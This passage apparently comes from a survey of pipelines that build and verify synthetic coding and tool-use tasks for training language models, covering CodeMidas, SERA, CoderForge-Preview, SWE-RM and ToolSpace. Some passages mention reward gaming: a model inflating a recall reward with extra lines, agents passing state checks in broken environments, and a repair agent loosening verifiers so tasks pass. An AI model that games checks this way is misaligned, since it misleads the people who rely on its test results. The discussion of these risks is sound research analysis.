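Poolside uses these tasks for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it drops tasks that the starting model always or never solved and samples the rest in proportion to one minus their pass rate. A task the model solves 25% of the time therefore appears three times as often as one it solves 75% of the time.

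SWE-smith can only break code that existing tests cover, and Poolside can only use commits that come with tests. Plenty of working code has neither kind of test. CodeMidas has agents write new tests for it, while some developers keep training data without running any tests.

### How CodeMidas makes a task

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds each coding task with source code as the only task-specific input. An agent searches a project for a feature that outside users can call and whose effects they can observe, such as a command-line tool or a library function. It favors features that involve several parts of the codebase. It then deletes the feature's core, adjusts the surrounding code so the project still makes sense, and saves the original as the reference solution.

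The agent also writes the task statement, which describes the inputs, the visible behaviour and the names that other code relies on. It leaves the algorithm and internal structure to the solver.

In an invented example, a program for sharing expenses has a function, `split_bill`, that divides an amount in cents among several people and charges any leftover cents to the first people on the list. The agent deletes the function and writes that the shares must be whole cents, add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. Refunds are negative totals, and a request with no people must raise a `ValueError`.

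Next, an agent chooses inputs for each requirement, runs the original function on them and records the results. It turns these into tests, and a review checks every test for demands that the statement doesn't support.

| Input | What the original does | What the final test requires |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cents, 3 people | Returns 300, 300, 300 | Exactly this result |
| 1,000 cents, 3 people | Returns 334, 333, 333 | Three whole numbers that add up to 1,000 and differ by at most 1 |
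| −1,000 cents, 3 people | Returns −333, −333, −334 | Three whole numbers that add up to −1,000 and differ by at most 1 |
| 1,000 cents, 0 people | Raises `ValueError` with the message "Need at least one person" | A `ValueError` with any message |

The statement determines the answer for 900 cents, so the test uses the recorded value. For 1,000 cents, the statement doesn't specify who pays the extra cent, so a solution that charges the last person must also pass. If a test depends on an internal name and the agent can't rewrite it to check behaviour instead, the pipeline rejects the task.

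The pipeline then prepares a container and removes anything that might reveal the deleted code, including compiled files, cached copies and the project's own tests of the feature. It runs the new tests in six fresh containers, two without the function and four with the original function. Both runs without it must fail, and all four with it must pass. The repetition catches tests whose results vary from run to run.

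These checks cover only two cases, the original solution and no solution. The pipeline then has agents attempt the task to see how well the tests work on other solutions. One agent searches the container for leftover copies of the answer, and the pipeline rejects the task if a separate review confirms a leak. Another agent makes four honest attempts, and a reviewing agent checks whether the tests passed or failed each one correctly.

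Suppose three of four attempts at `split_bill` pass. The fourth fails because it rounds towards zero, so it divides the refund into three shares of −333 and loses a cent. The reviewer agrees with all four verdicts. If the test had still required 334, 333, 333, an attempt that charged the extra cent to the last person would have failed unfairly. The reviewer should then have reported a false rejection, and the pipeline would have discarded the task.

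Finally, a strong model attempts the task several times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if some attempts pass and others fail. For example, if five of eight attempts at `split_bill` pass, the task enters the training set. Unlike the pass-rate filter that Zhang and colleagues tested on SWE-Gym, this filter comes after a search for faulty tests.

### The dataset and the training results

The finished set has 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. Python accounts for 21.4% of the tasks, TypeScript for 18.3% and Go for 16.2%. The tasks are much larger than the `split_bill` example. The median reference solution changes 142 lines, compared with 5 for the bugs in SWE-smith, and about two thirds of the solutions change at least two source files.

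Ye and colleagues used the tasks to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model with GRPO. The model made 32 attempts at each task, with up to 500 turns per attempt. The training signal for each attempt was its score minus the mean score of the task's 32 attempts, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

Scores rose on all five outside benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to existing projects, and RepoZero C2Rust, which tests translation from C to Rust. The table shows scores on three of the five and on 200 CodeMidas tasks held back from training. The DeepSWE benchmark shares its name with the training project described earlier.

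| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Repairing reported problems | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | Building whole programs | 4.5% | 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| Held-back CodeMidas tasks | Restoring deleted features | 35.0% | 44.7% |

The ProgramBench figure is the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests. The improvements on ProgramBench and DeepSWE are the strongest evidence that the model learned something general from the training, because neither benchmark involves restoring a deleted feature.

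To measure the value of filtering, Ye and colleagues also trained on about 8,000 tasks taken before the cleaning, the six-container check and the attempt-based filters. They trained on smaller samples of the filtered tasks too.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-back CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
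| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |

On both tests, 1,000 filtered tasks did at least as well as 8,000 unfiltered ones. The full filtered set beat the unfiltered one by about 4.5 points on each test, but by only 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The experiment tests the cleaning and filters together, so it can't show which of them helped. Part of the benefit may come from removing tasks that the model always or never solves.

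Ye and colleagues conclude that more good tasks lead to better results, but the evidence for this is weaker. Training used a batch size of 32, and the published curves end at step 70. If that means 32 tasks per step, each run went through about 2,240 tasks, not enough to exhaust either of the two larger sets. The number of available tasks would then explain little of the gap between their scores. The smallest set may well have been too small, since its score peaked at step 30, after about 960 tasks, or nearly one full pass through the set.

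How the model worked also changed between early and late training. It read or searched the code more before its first edit, an average of 40.1 times, up from 27.2. The share of its code that had already appeared in its reasoning rose from 36% to 63%. The number of distinct checks it ran after its last edit rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.5.

Only checking was clearly linked to success. Among attempts at the same task by the same version of the model, those in which the model wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The difference for extra reading and searching was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. The link with checking may not be causal, because an attempt that is going well leaves more time for checks.

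More reading didn't always mean longer attempts. On ProgramBench, reading and search calls before the first edit rose from 55.7 to 83.6, while the average attempt fell from 155 turns to 123.

Xiaomi has since made CodeMidas one of five ways it produces coding tasks. The others start from GitHub changes, employees' requests, detailed specifications, and tasks that agents extend into longer ones. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), reinforcement learning on a mixture of coding, office, visual and security tasks raised the larger of two new models from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE. Because the model was trained on the whole mixture, it is impossible to tell how much CodeMidas contributed.

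### When the original code is wrong

Running a program shows what it does, which isn't always what it should do. Programmers call tests recorded from a program's actual behaviour *characterization tests*, and use them to notice changes in old software without assuming that its behaviour is correct. CodeMidas requires the original code to pass every test, so an accepted test can't expose a bug in that code.

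Suppose the original `split_bill` lost a cent on refunds, returning three shares of −333. If the statement required the shares to add up to the total, the original would fail a test of that rule, so the pipeline would have to drop the test or the whole task. If it dropped only the test, solutions with the same bug would pass. If it recorded the three faulty shares as the expected result, correct solutions would fail.

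The agent might also have read the faulty code and written in the statement that leftover cents of a refund are discarded. The rule would be strange, but the task would be fair, because a solver who followed the statement would pass. A disagreement between the statement and the tests is therefore a greater danger for training than the bug itself.

Models tend to treat bugs as intended behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods, using both the buggy and the repaired version of each. The buggy code led to more tests that demanded the wrong behaviour and fewer that caught the bug. One method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but it treated matching texts as different when Java stored them in different types of object. A model that saw this code wrote a test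 requiring the wrong answer.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) similarly found that a model judging existing tests was worse at recognising correct ones when the code it was given contained a bug.

Zhao and colleagues got better tests by having a model describe what the method was meant to do, then writing tests from the description alone. Providing the description alongside the buggy code helped much less. CodeMidas also bases its tests on a written statement, but the expected values still come from running the original code, so its tests are only partly protected from bugs in that code.

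### Accidental details and remembered code

The review of each test and the four trial attempts are meant to catch tests that demand accidental details, such as who pays the extra cent, but four attempts may be too few. If one correct solution in ten charges the last person and the test rejects it, there is a 66% chance that four correct attempts all miss the problem. Among 32 correct attempts during training, there is a 97% chance that at least one is wrongly penalised for this. An unfair test can also produce the mixture of passes and failures that the final filter selects. Ye and colleagues don't estimate how many such tests remain.

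The deleted code is also public, so the solving model may have seen it in earlier training. Developers can delete later commits from a project's history and cut off internet access, but they can't remove what the model has already memorized. In reinforcement learning, a memorized solution earns the same reward as one the model worked out.

Some models have memorized a good deal of public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models rebuild 186 public projects from specifications and counted how many 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original. The overlap was above 50% on 24 to 30 projects for each of three models, and never reached 50% for eight others. CodeMidas tasks are similar, since the solver must also write a long piece of code that is already public.

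In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, models saw the first 40% of a section of a code change and had to continue it. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the sections almost word for word, and two other Claude models reproduced about 15% and 14%. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models reproduced between 1.7% and 9.7%, about the same as their rates on code written after their training data ended, which they couldn't have memorised.

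This memory did not measurably help the models pass the tests. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate was 4.6 percentage points lower on projects it remembered than on the rest, and Claude Opus 5's was 8.9 points higher. Both differences could be due to chance, but the data for Opus 5 are also consistent with an advantage of more than 20 points. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful solutions with the original changes on refactoring and test-writing tasks, and found no sign that leading models could solve the tasks by recalling the answer.

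Ye and colleagues didn't test whether MiMo-V2.5 remembered the code they deleted, so the model may have earned some of its training rewards by recalling that code. They did check that no benchmark task was in the training set, so it can't have improved on the benchmarks by practising their exact tasks.

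## SERA: coding-agent data kept without running tests

Checking a coding task with tests requires a container in which the project runs, with the right version of every library, and tests that cover the relevant code. Many real projects have neither. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) merged several public collections into more than 180,000 Python tasks, but only about 13,500 came with a container.

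CodeMidas makes up for a shortage of tests by having agents write them, but it still has to get every project running. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) uses no tests. Its method, Soft Verified Generation, has an agent make the same change to a project twice and compares the text of the two versions.

### Making the same change twice

The pipeline picks a function at random from one of 121 Python projects, along with one of 51 general kinds of bug. It then tells a teacher model that the function has a bug of that kind, although nobody has planted one and there may not be one. The prompt is deliberately vague, and the teacher often responds by tidying the code or improving its documentation, which is also common in real software work. About 2% of the time, the teacher decides afterwards that its change didn't fit the prompt and tries again with another kind of bug.

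The teacher then reads the record of this attempt and writes a task description in the style of a pull request, the note programmers attach to a proposed change. In a second attempt, the teacher tries to make the same change using only the description and the original code. The agent works in a container and can run commands during both attempts, but SERA does not use tests to judge the result.

Finally, the pipeline calculates how much of the first patch, $P_1$, reappears in the second, $P_2$:

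$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

This is *line-level recall*, the share of the first patch's changed lines that the second patch also contains. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if $r = 1$, soft-verified if $0 < r < 1$, and unverified if $r = 0$.

In an invented example, a function returns `sum(scores) / len(scores)`, so it crashes if the list is empty or a score is missing. The first attempt adds three lines above the calculation:

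```python
scores = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
if not scores:
    return 0
```

| What the second attempt adds | $r$ | Does the function work? |
|---|---|---|
| The same three lines | 1 | Yes |
| The same lines, but with `if len(scores) == 0:` in the middle | 0.67 | Yes |
| Only the last two lines | 0.67 | No, it still crashes on a missing score |
| The same three lines, then `scores = scores[1:]` | 1 | No, it ignores the first score |

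The formula gives a working patch and a broken one the same score of 0.67, and it never penalises extra lines. It also uses the first patch as the standard, which nobody has checked either.

Shen and colleagues defend the measure with data from 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents with higher recall also solved more tasks. But the data are averages over whole evaluations, so they don't show that recall predicts whether a particular patch is right. The reference patches in those evaluations were also real fixes that pass the benchmark's tests, whereas SERA compares a model's patch with an earlier patch from the same model.

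### Raising the threshold made little difference

To test how much verification matters, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on second attempts with a minimum $r$ of 0 (which keeps everything), 0.25, 0.75 or 1. With up to 7,400 trajectories, all four thresholds gave similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, as did training on first attempts, which have nothing to be compared with. The differences between thresholds were not statistically significant (p = 0.066), but three runs per condition could easily be too few to detect a gap of one or two points.

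One explanation is that a model can learn as much from wrong patches as from right ones. Another is that recall separates the two poorly. If wrong patches pass the threshold about as often as right ones, raising it doesn't increase the share of right patches, so scores would stay the same even if correctness mattered a lot. The synthetic tasks have no tests, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

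After seeing these results, Shen and colleagues trained their main model, SERA-32B, on about 25,000 second attempts without requiring a minimum recall. They therefore did not use soft verification to select its data, despite the model's name.

Removing the reasoning from the trajectories had a much larger effect. With 4,200 trajectories, the model scored 41.0% when it trained on the reasoning and tool calls, and 23.0% when it trained on the tool calls alone. The untrained model scored 24.4%.

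### Scores and costs

SERA-32B solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context window and 54.2% with a 64,000-token window. Its teacher model, GLM-4.6, solved 60.8% with a 32,000-token window.

Shen and colleagues also compared their data with SWE-smith's test-checked data, using 4,776 trajectories from each and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher for both. Qwen3-32B scored 30.0% after training on SERA's hard-verified trajectories and 25.3% after training on SWE-smith's. The two datasets differed in their tasks as well as their checks, so the variety of SERA's tasks may explain the gap. An older model, Qwen2.5, scored higher than Qwen3-32B after training on SWE-smith's data, reaching 32.6%.

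The claims that SERA is 26 and 57 times cheaper compare the cost of reaching a particular score:

| Rival method | Score to match | Rival's cost | SERA's estimated cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-Agent, trained by reinforcement learning | 39.4% | $9,202 | $352 | 26 |
| SWE-smith, synthetic tasks with tests | 32.6% | about $3,400 | $60 | 57 |

SERA's cost estimates come from a curve fitted to its training runs. The $60 estimate is plausible because it is just below the cost of the smallest actual run, which was $75 and scored 33.5%. The ratio of 57 arises because SERA's teacher costs less to run and its student needs fewer examples. Dropping tests has little effect on this ratio, since the cost breakdown covers the teacher's tokens, writing the task descriptions and training, but not building containers or running tests. The reinforcement-learning ratio also depends on which project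 SERA is compared with. SERA was 9.6 times cheaper than the DeepSWE training project.

Skipping tests is most useful for a company that wants an agent specialised in its own private code. Shen and colleagues simulated this case with Django, a web framework. For about $1,300, they trained a model on 8,000 Django trajectories. It solved 52.2% of the benchmark's Django tasks, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%. But Django is public, so the model's earlier training data probably included its code.

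### CoderForge-Preview keeps only what passes

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), by contrast, trained only on trajectories that passed tests. Qwen3-Coder-480B made several attempts at each of 51,201 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, at a cost of about $130,000. Of the 258,134 trajectories, 155,144 passed. Qwen3-32B, trained on the passing trajectories, reached 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified, 23.0 points above its starting score.

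That is 5.2 points higher than SERA-32B's best score, but the tests may not be the reason. CoderForge-Preview has six times as many trajectories as SERA and a different teacher, and its model trained on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for SERA's.

Together AI reports that the failing trajectories took 18–28% more steps on average, and argues that leaving them out should teach the model to work efficiently. It didn't train a model on the failing trajectories for comparison, and the extra steps may partly reflect harder tasks.

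Passing trajectories also vary a lot in quality. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored CoderForge-Preview's passing trajectories on how orderly the work was. A trajectory scored higher if the agent narrowed its search to the relevant files, did what it had just said it would do, and tried something different after an error. On one task that both agents passed, the orderly one took 36 steps, while the disorderly one took 73 and had many interrupted commands.

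Li and colleagues then trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on 1,024 trajectories of each kind:

| Training data, all of it passing | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Least orderly | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Most orderly | 27.6% |

They trained each version only once, so the smaller gaps could be noise. The 5.8-point gap between the most and least orderly sets is less likely to be noise, since repeated runs in Shen and colleagues' experiments typically varied by about 1.2 points.

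### Does the outcome matter for imitation?

CoderForge-Preview's trajectories average about 41,000 tokens, but the tests check only the final result. An agent may find the right file and reproduce the bug, then fail because it gets one condition wrong. Most of that trajectory is still worth imitating. If fine-tuning mainly teaches working habits like these, filtering by outcome should matter less than the quality of the steps. SERA's result without reasoning and Li and colleagues' comparison both fit this explanation.

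More direct comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data have given conflicting results. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on every trajectory for a set of synthetic tasks, and 5.1% after training on only the successful ones. The paper suggests that failed trajectories expose the model to realistic errors and ways to recover from them. But the unfiltered set was three times larger, and a model wrote the tests with no reference solution to check them against, so the filter may have discarded many good trajectories.

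In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) found no benefit from training on 500 successful trajectories instead of 500 random ones (p = 0.78). But Han measured how well a small model predicted the text of other trajectories, not how many tasks it solved.

Other experiments favour filtering. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) found that, with the same collection of trajectories and the same number of training tokens, keeping only the successes worked better than weighting every trajectory equally. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) found that dropping failed trajectories raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4%, while keeping them and having a judge mark the wrong steps raised it by 3.7%. The marked steps stayed in the model's context during training, but the model wasn't trained to imitate them, so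 it could still learn how to recover from mistakes. Outcomes therefore provide some useful information, but a filter that discards whole trajectories also discards good steps.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports the largest effect of filtering. It trained GLM-4.6 on trajectories the model had produced itself. The model solved 61.8% of SWE-bench tasks when a filter had removed poor trajectories, and 9.0% without the filter. Averaged over five benchmarks, the filtered data raised its score only from 0.405 to 0.421, while the unfiltered data lowered it to 0.205. A model trained on its own output has little new to learn from it, but can still learn to repeat its own mistakes. SERA's student learned from a much stronger model, which may explain why the results differ so much, though no experiment has varied both the teacher and the filter.

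Shen and colleagues expect that correct code may matter more once a model has learned the basic skills, but they couldn't test this at their scale. A cleaner experiment would compare training on equal amounts of passing and failing work by the same teacher on the same tasks. Other researchers could run this experiment, since Together AI has published both kinds of work.

Letting an agent run code while it works may also be valuable, even if nobody uses the results to filter the data. Ludwig and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 300,000 trajectories in which the agent was forbidden to run Python. They then trained it on 13,000 in which the agent could run code, without checking whether those attempts had succeeded. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.5% to 62.2%. When the final model couldn't run code during the benchmark, it scored 57.7%, so the second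 stage seems mainly to have taught it to use the results of running code.

### SWE-RM and the verdict in reinforcement learning

Wrong verdicts can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning, so SERA's results don't show that reinforcement learning can do without tests. For example, line-level recall would be a risky reward because a model could raise it by adding more lines, some of which might match.

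Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to judge coding attempts without running anything. Unlike reward models for conversation, which predict what people prefer, SWE-RM predicts whether an attempt solved the task. It reads the whole trajectory and the final patch, then answers yes or no. If $l_y$ and $l_n$ are the log-probabilities of the two answers, the score is

$$s = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}.$$

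SWE-RM still depends on execution, because it was trained on about 100,000 trajectories labelled as successes or failures using fail-to-pass tests. Developers can use it on tasks that have no tests, but it may have learned some of the errors in those labels.

In their best reinforcement-learning run, Shum and colleagues combined the score, $s$, with test results. An attempt earned $1 + s$ if it passed the tests, $s$ if it failed, and $-0.5 + s$ if it didn't finish. Since $s$ is between 0 and 1, a passing attempt never earned less than a failing one. The score mainly separated attempts with the same test result. Even if all the attempts at a task fail, one that nearly worked can earn 0.6 and one that was far off 0.1, so the model can still learn from the task.

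The model trained on the combined reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the model improved quickly at first but did less well later in training. On four other benchmarks, it did about as well as the model trained on tests alone.

A scorer that is good at picking the best of several attempts can still fail as a reward in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their scorer, which raised an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they chose among its attempts. When used for reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Choosing the best attempt only requires that the top-scoring attempt be right, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. The version that failed was worse at ranking right attempts above wrong ones, and its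 scores were poorly *calibrated*, meaning that they didn't match how often attempts succeeded (about 90% of attempts that score 0.9 should be right). A model trained with another poorly calibrated scorer reached 15.0% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 30.0% when trained with tests alone.

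## Sage S2.1 Flash: tool-use tasks checked by the state they leave behind

An agent that issues a refund or moves a meeting may not write any code that could be tested, but its actions change something, such as a database record, a file or a booking in an online service. A pipeline can save the starting state, let the agent work, and then run a script that checks what changed. If the agent reports a refund but the database has no record of one, the attempt fails.

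Sage S2.1 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, learned tool use partly from tasks checked by the state they leave behind. According to the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), the tasks come from ToolSpace, a method that runs a series of tool calls and then has a model write a task that those calls solve.

### Earlier versions from DeepSeek and Moonshot

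Two Chinese developers had already generated tool-use tasks on a large scale in 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that takes a category such as travel planning, fills a database with information from the web and writes tools for reading it. The agent then writes a simple task, a solution and a function that checks the result. It makes the task harder step by step. The solution may use only the tools, never the database directly, so a passing solution shows that the tools are enough to complete the task.

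One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A plan can be checked with a few comparisons, even though finding one takes a long search.

DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These make up about 5% of its more than 85,000 agent tasks. Most of the others are web search or coding tasks that use real tools. On a sample of 50 generated tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%.

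If the solution fails the check, DeepSeek's agent may rewrite either one, so a pass has the same weakness as in Llama 3's pipeline.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used more than 3,000 real tools and over 20,000 synthetic ones. A simulator supplied many of the tool results, and a judge checked the trajectories against a rubric, so Moonshot relied less on execution.

### From recorded calls to a graph of tools

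DeepSeek's agent builds the database before the tools. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *ToolSpace* that tools invented to fit a database may not behave like real ones, so they start from more than 200,000 recorded trajectories. Many of these come from real services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

ToolSpace turns the recordings into a graph. Each node is a tool with a particular pattern of arguments, so searching mail by sender and searching it by date are separate nodes. Fixed rules link two calls if one directly followed the other in a recording and they are related in one of these ways:

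| Link | Relation between the calls | Share of links |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The second call uses a value that the first returned | 69% |
| State | The first call changes an object that the second reads or changes | 25% |
| Retry | The first call fails, and a different tool then succeeds | 6% |

The weight of a link from call $i$ to call $j$ is

$$w(i,j) = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times call $i$ appears and $N_{ij}$ the number of times $j$ comes straight after it. If a calendar search appears 200 times and a room booking follows it 50 times, the weight is 0.25. ToolSpace drops rare links, as well as data links that rest on a coincidence, such as two calls that both contain the setting "limit=10".

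The finished graph has 77,760 nodes from 2,042 tools. ToolSpace groups closely linked tools into 804 environments, of which only 181 contain a tool that can change anything. It builds databases for those 181, and for the rest it restores a starting state from recorded results or replays the results. This saves a lot of work. But when no tool can change an environment, its final state is the same whether or not the agent succeeded, so the verifier has to rely on the information the agent retrieved.

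### A worked example

To make a task, ToolSpace walks through the graph and runs each call as it goes. At each step, it picks from the linked calls whose inputs are available and which the current state allows, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. If the call fails or has the wrong effect, ToolSpace restores the previous state and tries another.

Here is an invented walk through a mail service, a calendar and a room-booking system:

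| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for mail from Priya | "Twelve people are coming to Thursday's budget review" |
| Find the budget review in the calendar | Event 41, Thursday 14:00–15:00, room B |
| Book room A for that hour | Fails because room A is taken, so ToolSpace goes back a step |
| List free rooms with at least 12 seats | Rooms C and D |
| Book room C | Booking confirmed |
| Change the room for event 41 to C | Calendar updated |

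ToolSpace leaves out the failed booking and keeps the other five calls. A model then writes an instruction that doesn't name the tools or give the order of the calls: "Priya has emailed about the number of people coming to Thursday's budget review. Book a free room that is big enough for that time, and update the calendar."

ToolSpace also generates scripts that check the final state, important intermediate states and any information that the results must contain. It replays the five calls from the starting state and keeps the task only if every check passes. A teacher model then attempts the task from the instruction alone, and its trajectory enters the training set only if it passes the same checks.

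A good script for this task would accept a booking for any free room with at least 12 seats, provided that the calendar shows the same room and every other event is unchanged. The check on other events serves the same purpose as a pass-to-pass test. A bad script would copy the walk too closely by requiring room C and an intermediate state in which room C is booked but the calendar still shows room B.

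| What the agent does | Good script | Script that copies the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Books room C, then updates the calendar | Pass | Pass |
| Books room D, then updates the calendar | Pass | False rejection |
| Changes the calendar to room C, then books it | Pass | False rejection |
| Changes the calendar but books nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Reports success without doing anything | Fail | Fail |

### What building the solution first can and can't guarantee

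Every task made this way has at least one solution, because ToolSpace has run it. But the replay runs the stored calls without using the instruction. If the instruction didn't mention Priya's email, the replay would still pass, although an agent might not have enough information to book a room of the right size. The teacher's attempt catches some of these omissions.

The replay also can't show whether the checks accept other solutions. Stored results add to the problem, because a search worded differently may not match any of them.

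In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) plan the solution before building the environment and check that no other answer is equally defensible. One of their examples shows how difficult this check is. A manager asks whether a company's suppliers of metal parts in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". The database includes 12 deliveries filed under an old name for the metals category. The verifier penalises an agent that counts them, although a careful analyst might well do so.

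*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests its verifiers on both the reference solution and altered versions of it, which leave out a step or enter a wrong value, to check that the verifiers reject the altered ones. It keeps a task only if at least two of five independent attempts succeed. In a sample of tasks, an agent lost no credit for making its queries in a different order, but this is an easy case because the order of lookups doesn't affect the final state.

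Random walks can also produce unrealistic tasks. Each link in ToolSpace's graph reflects something an agent really did, but its weight is based on only one pair of calls, so a long walk may consist of plausible steps that together serve no purpose a person would have. The model then has to invent a purpose. The links also reflect how earlier agents behaved, and many of those agents were working on synthetic requests. Yu and colleagues make unrealistic tasks less likely by assessing whether a set of operations makes a coherent job before they build the task. They acknowledge that their environments still lack the noisy responses and changing interfaces of real services.

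A final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it, and Sage's developers separately review their coding trajectories for cheating.

### Results of training on ToolSpace data

The teacher model, Kimi K3, produced 34,376 passing trajectories. Dong and colleagues report averages only for the 21,385 trajectories with at least five tool calls, which have a mean of 18.86 calls and 2.29 environments. The average across all passing trajectories must be about 12 or 13 calls. The longest trajectory has 209 calls.

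They trained three models and tested them on seven benchmarks of office work, banking, legal work and other tool use. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | 44.6 | 56.6 | Not tried |

Reinforcement learning used only 653 tasks, each of which the 35-billion-parameter model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts.

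After training, GLM-5.2 scored higher than its teacher, Kimi K3, on all seven benchmarks. Dong and colleagues argue that it must have learned more than how to copy Kimi K3. The filter may partly explain the result, since GLM-5.2 imitated only the teacher's successes. GLM-5.2 had also outscored Kimi K3 on two of the benchmarks before training.

The recorded links seem to help. The average score on five benchmarks was 49.1 with recorded links and 42.3 when a model judged which tools belonged together. Without rollback, the average was 45.7. Dong and colleagues didn't compare passing trajectories with unfiltered ones in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much the state checks contributed.

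The variety of environments probably helped too. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 9.2 with data from one sixteenth of the environments, 33.8 with data from one eighth and 45.8 with data from all of them. With a sixteenth of the full dataset, it scored 25.2.

On the same seven benchmarks, Sage S2.1 Flash scored 2.3 to 8.4 points higher than GLM-5.3-Flash, which appears to be the model it was built from. Because Sage was also trained on search, coding, security and office tasks, it isn't clear from the scores how much of the gain came from ToolSpace.

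### Generated environments are often broken

A state check is only as reliable as the environment that records the state. If a generated booking system lets two people reserve the same room, an agent can pass by doing something a real system would reject. In other environments, a missing button or a broken link makes the task impossible.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, along with 6,842 tasks. The websites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

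To repair a website, fixed rules and several model-based verifiers report each defect with its location and evidence. The system starts with serious defects and those that cause others, then checks the website again. After three rounds, the share of feasible tasks had risen to 90.7%, and the complete process reached 94.8%. It took an average of 18 minutes per website. Simpler methods repaired much less:

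| Method of checking | Feasible tasks | Tasks that people completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One model | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of five model reviews | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

Fixed rules slightly raised the number of feasible tasks, but people completed fewer of them. Rules can check that every link leads somewhere, but a task that passes may still not make sense as a whole.

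Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model with fewer than 10 million parameters and tested it on websites it hadn't seen. It completed 58.7% of tasks after training on fully repaired websites. When the repair process lacked the verifier that checks for impossible tasks, 75.6% of tasks were feasible and the trained model completed only 38.5%.

Impossible tasks could affect what the model learned because this experiment used PPO, a different algorithm from GRPO, and gave partial rewards for progress.

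Correct database updates also mattered. When an agent submits an order on one of these websites, a model proposes a change to the database, which is accepted only if it satisfies a set of rules. Without those rules, the share of updates that left the database in an invalid state rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the trained model's success rate fell to 48.1%. Nearly all the tasks were still feasible, so checking for impossible tasks would not have revealed the problem.

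Defects can also make a task look usefully difficult. Noronha and colleagues generated 350 office tasks, of which 57% were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and only 39% were hard. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143, so repair must have made at least 38 harder tasks easy. They also generated 300 tasks with *Agent World Model* (2026), an open pipeline that its developers had used to build 1,000 environments. Only 217 of the 300 tasks passed a manual review.

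An agent repairing a faulty task can make it pass by weakening the verifier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer pipeline in which several agents attempt each task and another inspects the results. A repair agent then fixes any errors and adjusts checks that are too easy or too hard, and the task goes through verification again. Under Sage's stricter rules for office tasks, a repair may not change a reference answer, delete a check or loosen a tolerance just to get a passing score.

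### Which checks matter most

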